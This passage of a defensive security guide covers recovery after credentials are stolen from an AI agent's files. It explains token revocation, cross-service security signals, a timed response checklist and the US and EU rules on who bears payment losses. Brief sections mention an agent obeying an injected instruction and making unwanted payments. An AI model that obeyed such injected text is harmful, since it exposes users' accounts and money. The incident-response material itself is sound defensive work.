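Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that changing a password revokes both access and refresh tokens for applications that use mail scopes, so Trend Micro's statement that OAuth tokens survive password changes is too broad. Applications built on Google's Apps Script are an exception, and Google reports no effect on app passwords, which are separate passwords for older mail programs. Connections already open through IMAP, a mail protocol, can continue until their access token expires, usually within an hour.

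Google's policy of revoking tokens after a password change covers only certain products, so a user can't count on a new password to cancel a token that can read only the calendar. Changing the Google password also has no effect on an API key from another company.

| Action | What it stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting in the agent's settings | The agent | The grant and every stolen copy, unless the agent sends a revocation call |
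| Revoking the refresh token | Renewal by anyone | Self-contained access tokens, until they expire |
| Removing the application at the provider | The whole grant | The same, and any data already copied |
| Changing the Google password | Most applications' access to mail | Apps Script, app passwords, and possibly tokens for other products |
| Signing out of all sessions | Stolen cookies | OAuth grants and API keys |
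| Deleting an API key | Every copy of the key | Other keys or accounts that the thief created with it |

### Announcing a revocation to other services

People often sign in to one service with an account at another. Suppose Sam uses a Google account to sign in to a shop, and a thief who has taken over that account does the same. The shop then sets its own session cookie in the thief's browser. Sam can recover the Google account and end every session there, but the thief's session at the shop continues unless the shop learns of the takeover.

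Google's *Protect user accounts with Cross-Account Protection* describes signed messages that report security events to services where people use their Google accounts. If Google ends a user's sessions, a participating service must end its own sessions for that user. If Google revokes a refresh token that an application has stored, the application must delete its copy and ask the user for consent again. Google identifies the token by its first 16 characters or a hash instead of sending it in full.

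A service receives these messages only if its developers have registered for them. Google retries delivery only a limited number of times, so a service that is offline for long may miss an event permanently.

The messages follow a family of standards that the OpenID Foundation finalized in September 2025. One of them, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), is written for "human or robotic users" and includes events for a revoked session and for a changed password or other credential. A message can give both the time of the revocation and the time of the notice. In one of the standard's examples, these are 168 seconds apart, and a shop could check the session's activity in between.

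The OpenID Foundation (2025) named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had adopted the standards, and described security systems that exchange warnings instantly. This works only if both the sending and receiving systems take part. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), from July, lists the minimum features products need to work together, but a product can comply without supporting every kind of event. A user can't tell from the outside which services receive these warnings, so the safe course is to sign out of each important service separately.

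### A response procedure for five credentials

Suppose the freelance programmer gets an alert at 09:00 from the fake key planted in the agent's `.env` file and can't trace the alert to the agent. The agent still has the five credentials from the original inventory, with the same broad permissions. The times below are targets for someone who has the inventory at hand.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Stop the agent, take the laptop offline, and switch to a device that the agent has never used |
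| 09:03 | At the mail provider, remove the agent's access, change the password and sign out all other sessions |
| 09:08 | Take a screenshot of the mailbox's recent activity |
| 09:10 | Revoke the code-host token |
| 09:12 | Replace the chat-bot token |
| 09:14 | Remove the agent's access to the calendar |
| 09:16 | Delete the model-provider key |
| 09:20 | Look for anything the thief left in the mailbox and at the code host |
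| 09:45 | Check each account that someone could recover through the mailbox |
| 10:15 | Repeat the 09:20 checks |
| 10:30 | Warn people who may have received messages from the thief |
| Afternoon | Clean the laptop, then give the agent new and narrower credentials |

The programmer revokes access to the mailbox first because a thief who can read it can reset other passwords as fast as the programmer changes them. The model key can wait a few minutes because its spending limit caps the loss at $500.

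The programmer revokes all five credentials before replacing any, except the chat-bot token, because many services cancel the old token when they issue a new one. In a routine replacement, the new key is installed first so that nothing stops working, but during a theft an interruption does less harm than leaving the old keys active. New keys shouldn't go onto the laptop until it is clean, or the same malware may copy them. Google suggests running trusted antivirus software or resetting the computer to factory settings.

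The screenshot comes early because Gmail's activity page shows only the last 10 IP addresses, and the programmer's own sign-ins may push the thief's address off the list.

#### What the thief may have left behind

A forwarding rule added by a thief keeps sending them mail after every token has been revoked. Google's *Gmail security tips* lists the settings to check: forwarding addresses, filters that forward or delete messages, other people with access to the account, extra "Send mail as" addresses, and the settings for outside mail programs. These are worth checking even if the agent's token didn't allow changes to them, because infostealers usually take browser cookies as well, and a thief with the mailbox's session cookie could have changed them.

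The programmer should check the code host for new access tokens, login keys, collaborators and automated jobs, and for code changes that nobody on the project recognises. The chat-bot account may have a new address to which the service delivers messages. The thief may have created a second key at the model provider if the first one allowed it.

The repeat at 10:15 catches anything the thief did after the revocation with an access token or open IMAP connection that still worked. With one-hour tokens, both should have stopped working by about 10:03.

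#### Accounts beyond the mailbox

The inventory marks the accounts that anyone with access to the mailbox could recover. Searching the mail for password resets is a useful start, but the stolen token permitted deletion, so finding none is only weak evidence that no password was reset. The programmer should open each important account, end its sessions and set a new password. Google's *Investigate suspicious activity on your account* extends this advice to any site that contacts the user at the Gmail address or whose password is saved in the Google Account.

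#### The people to warn

The programmer should write to anyone who received a message while the thief had access, starting with clients who might pay an invoice. The thief may have deleted sent messages, so regular clients need a warning even if the sent folder looks normal. A phone call is best for anything involving money, since an email from the same mailbox looks no more trustworthy than the thief's did. The warning should be specific, such as "Ignore any change to my bank details since Tuesday."

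Clients who emailed a password to the programmer need to change it. If the thief changed any of the software in the 40 repositories, the people who use it also need a warning.

#### Restarting the background jobs

The programmer's hosting platform holds copies of the code-host token and the model key. Deleting the project wouldn't protect those keys. Vercel told its customers to replace their keys before deleting projects or accounts, because stolen keys could still open other systems. Trend Micro adds that when a customer changes a stored value on Vercel, software that is already running keeps using the old value until the customer redeploys it. After entering the new keys, the programmer should therefore redeploy each job and check that it works.

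#### When nobody stole a credential

If the agent followed an injected instruction but revealed no credential, stopping the agent ends the harm. The programmer then has to delete the message containing the instruction, and anything it added to the agent's memory, before restarting. If someone gave orders through the programmer's chat account, the first step is to secure that account. Replacing the mailbox token wouldn't help. When the cause is unclear, revoking all access is the safer choice.

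### Who bears the loss

The answer depends on what the thief took, from what kind of account, and in which country.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, is the main US rule on unauthorised transfers from consumer bank accounts. It defines these as transfers that another person starts without the consumer's actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. A consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning about the theft is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, but the bank can charge for transfers made after the two days only if it shows that prompt notice would have prevented them. If a consumer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that lists it, their liability for transfers made after those 60 days can be unlimited.

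Suppose a thief uses Sam's banking login to take $800 on Monday, and Sam learns of it on Tuesday. If Sam tells the bank by Thursday, Sam loses no more than $50. If Sam waits and the thief takes another $900 on Friday, Sam could lose $500. Under the official interpretation of the rule, banks can't increase these amounts on the grounds that a consumer was careless, so Sam wouldn't lose more for having kept the login in an unprotected file.

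The rule is less clear when the agent makes the payment. Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. A company that runs a hosted agent could be such a person, but a program on Sam's laptop isn't a person, and a bank might treat its payments as Sam's own. If a hidden instruction made the agent pay a stranger, Sam could argue that the stranger started the transfer, but the text of the regulation doesn't settle the point.

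The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But authority can be apparent as well as actual, so a shop or bank might argue that Sam led others to believe the agent's purchases were authorised by giving it the card. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. An unwanted order that the agent placed within its permissions may therefore be binding.

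The freelance programmer has less protection for a business bank account, which Regulation E doesn't cover. Wire transfers and similar payments from such accounts fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted. If the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to, the customer may have to bear the loss unless they can prove that the thief didn't get in through their own staff, systems or information. The programmer would struggle to prove this if the thief took the login from the agent's folder. The rule applies whether or not the customer was at fault.

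None of these laws sets a similar limit for a stolen model key. The bill is a debt to the provider under its contract, so who pays depends on the provider's terms or goodwill.

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive normally limits a payer's loss from a stolen payment instrument to €50. A bank's record that someone used the instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment, which helps a user whose log doesn't show whether they or a thief made it. But a grossly negligent payer bears the whole loss. The directive's example of gross negligence is keeping payment credentials beside the payment instrument in a form that others can easily find and read. A bank could argue that an agent's plain-text file of card details and passwords fits that description.
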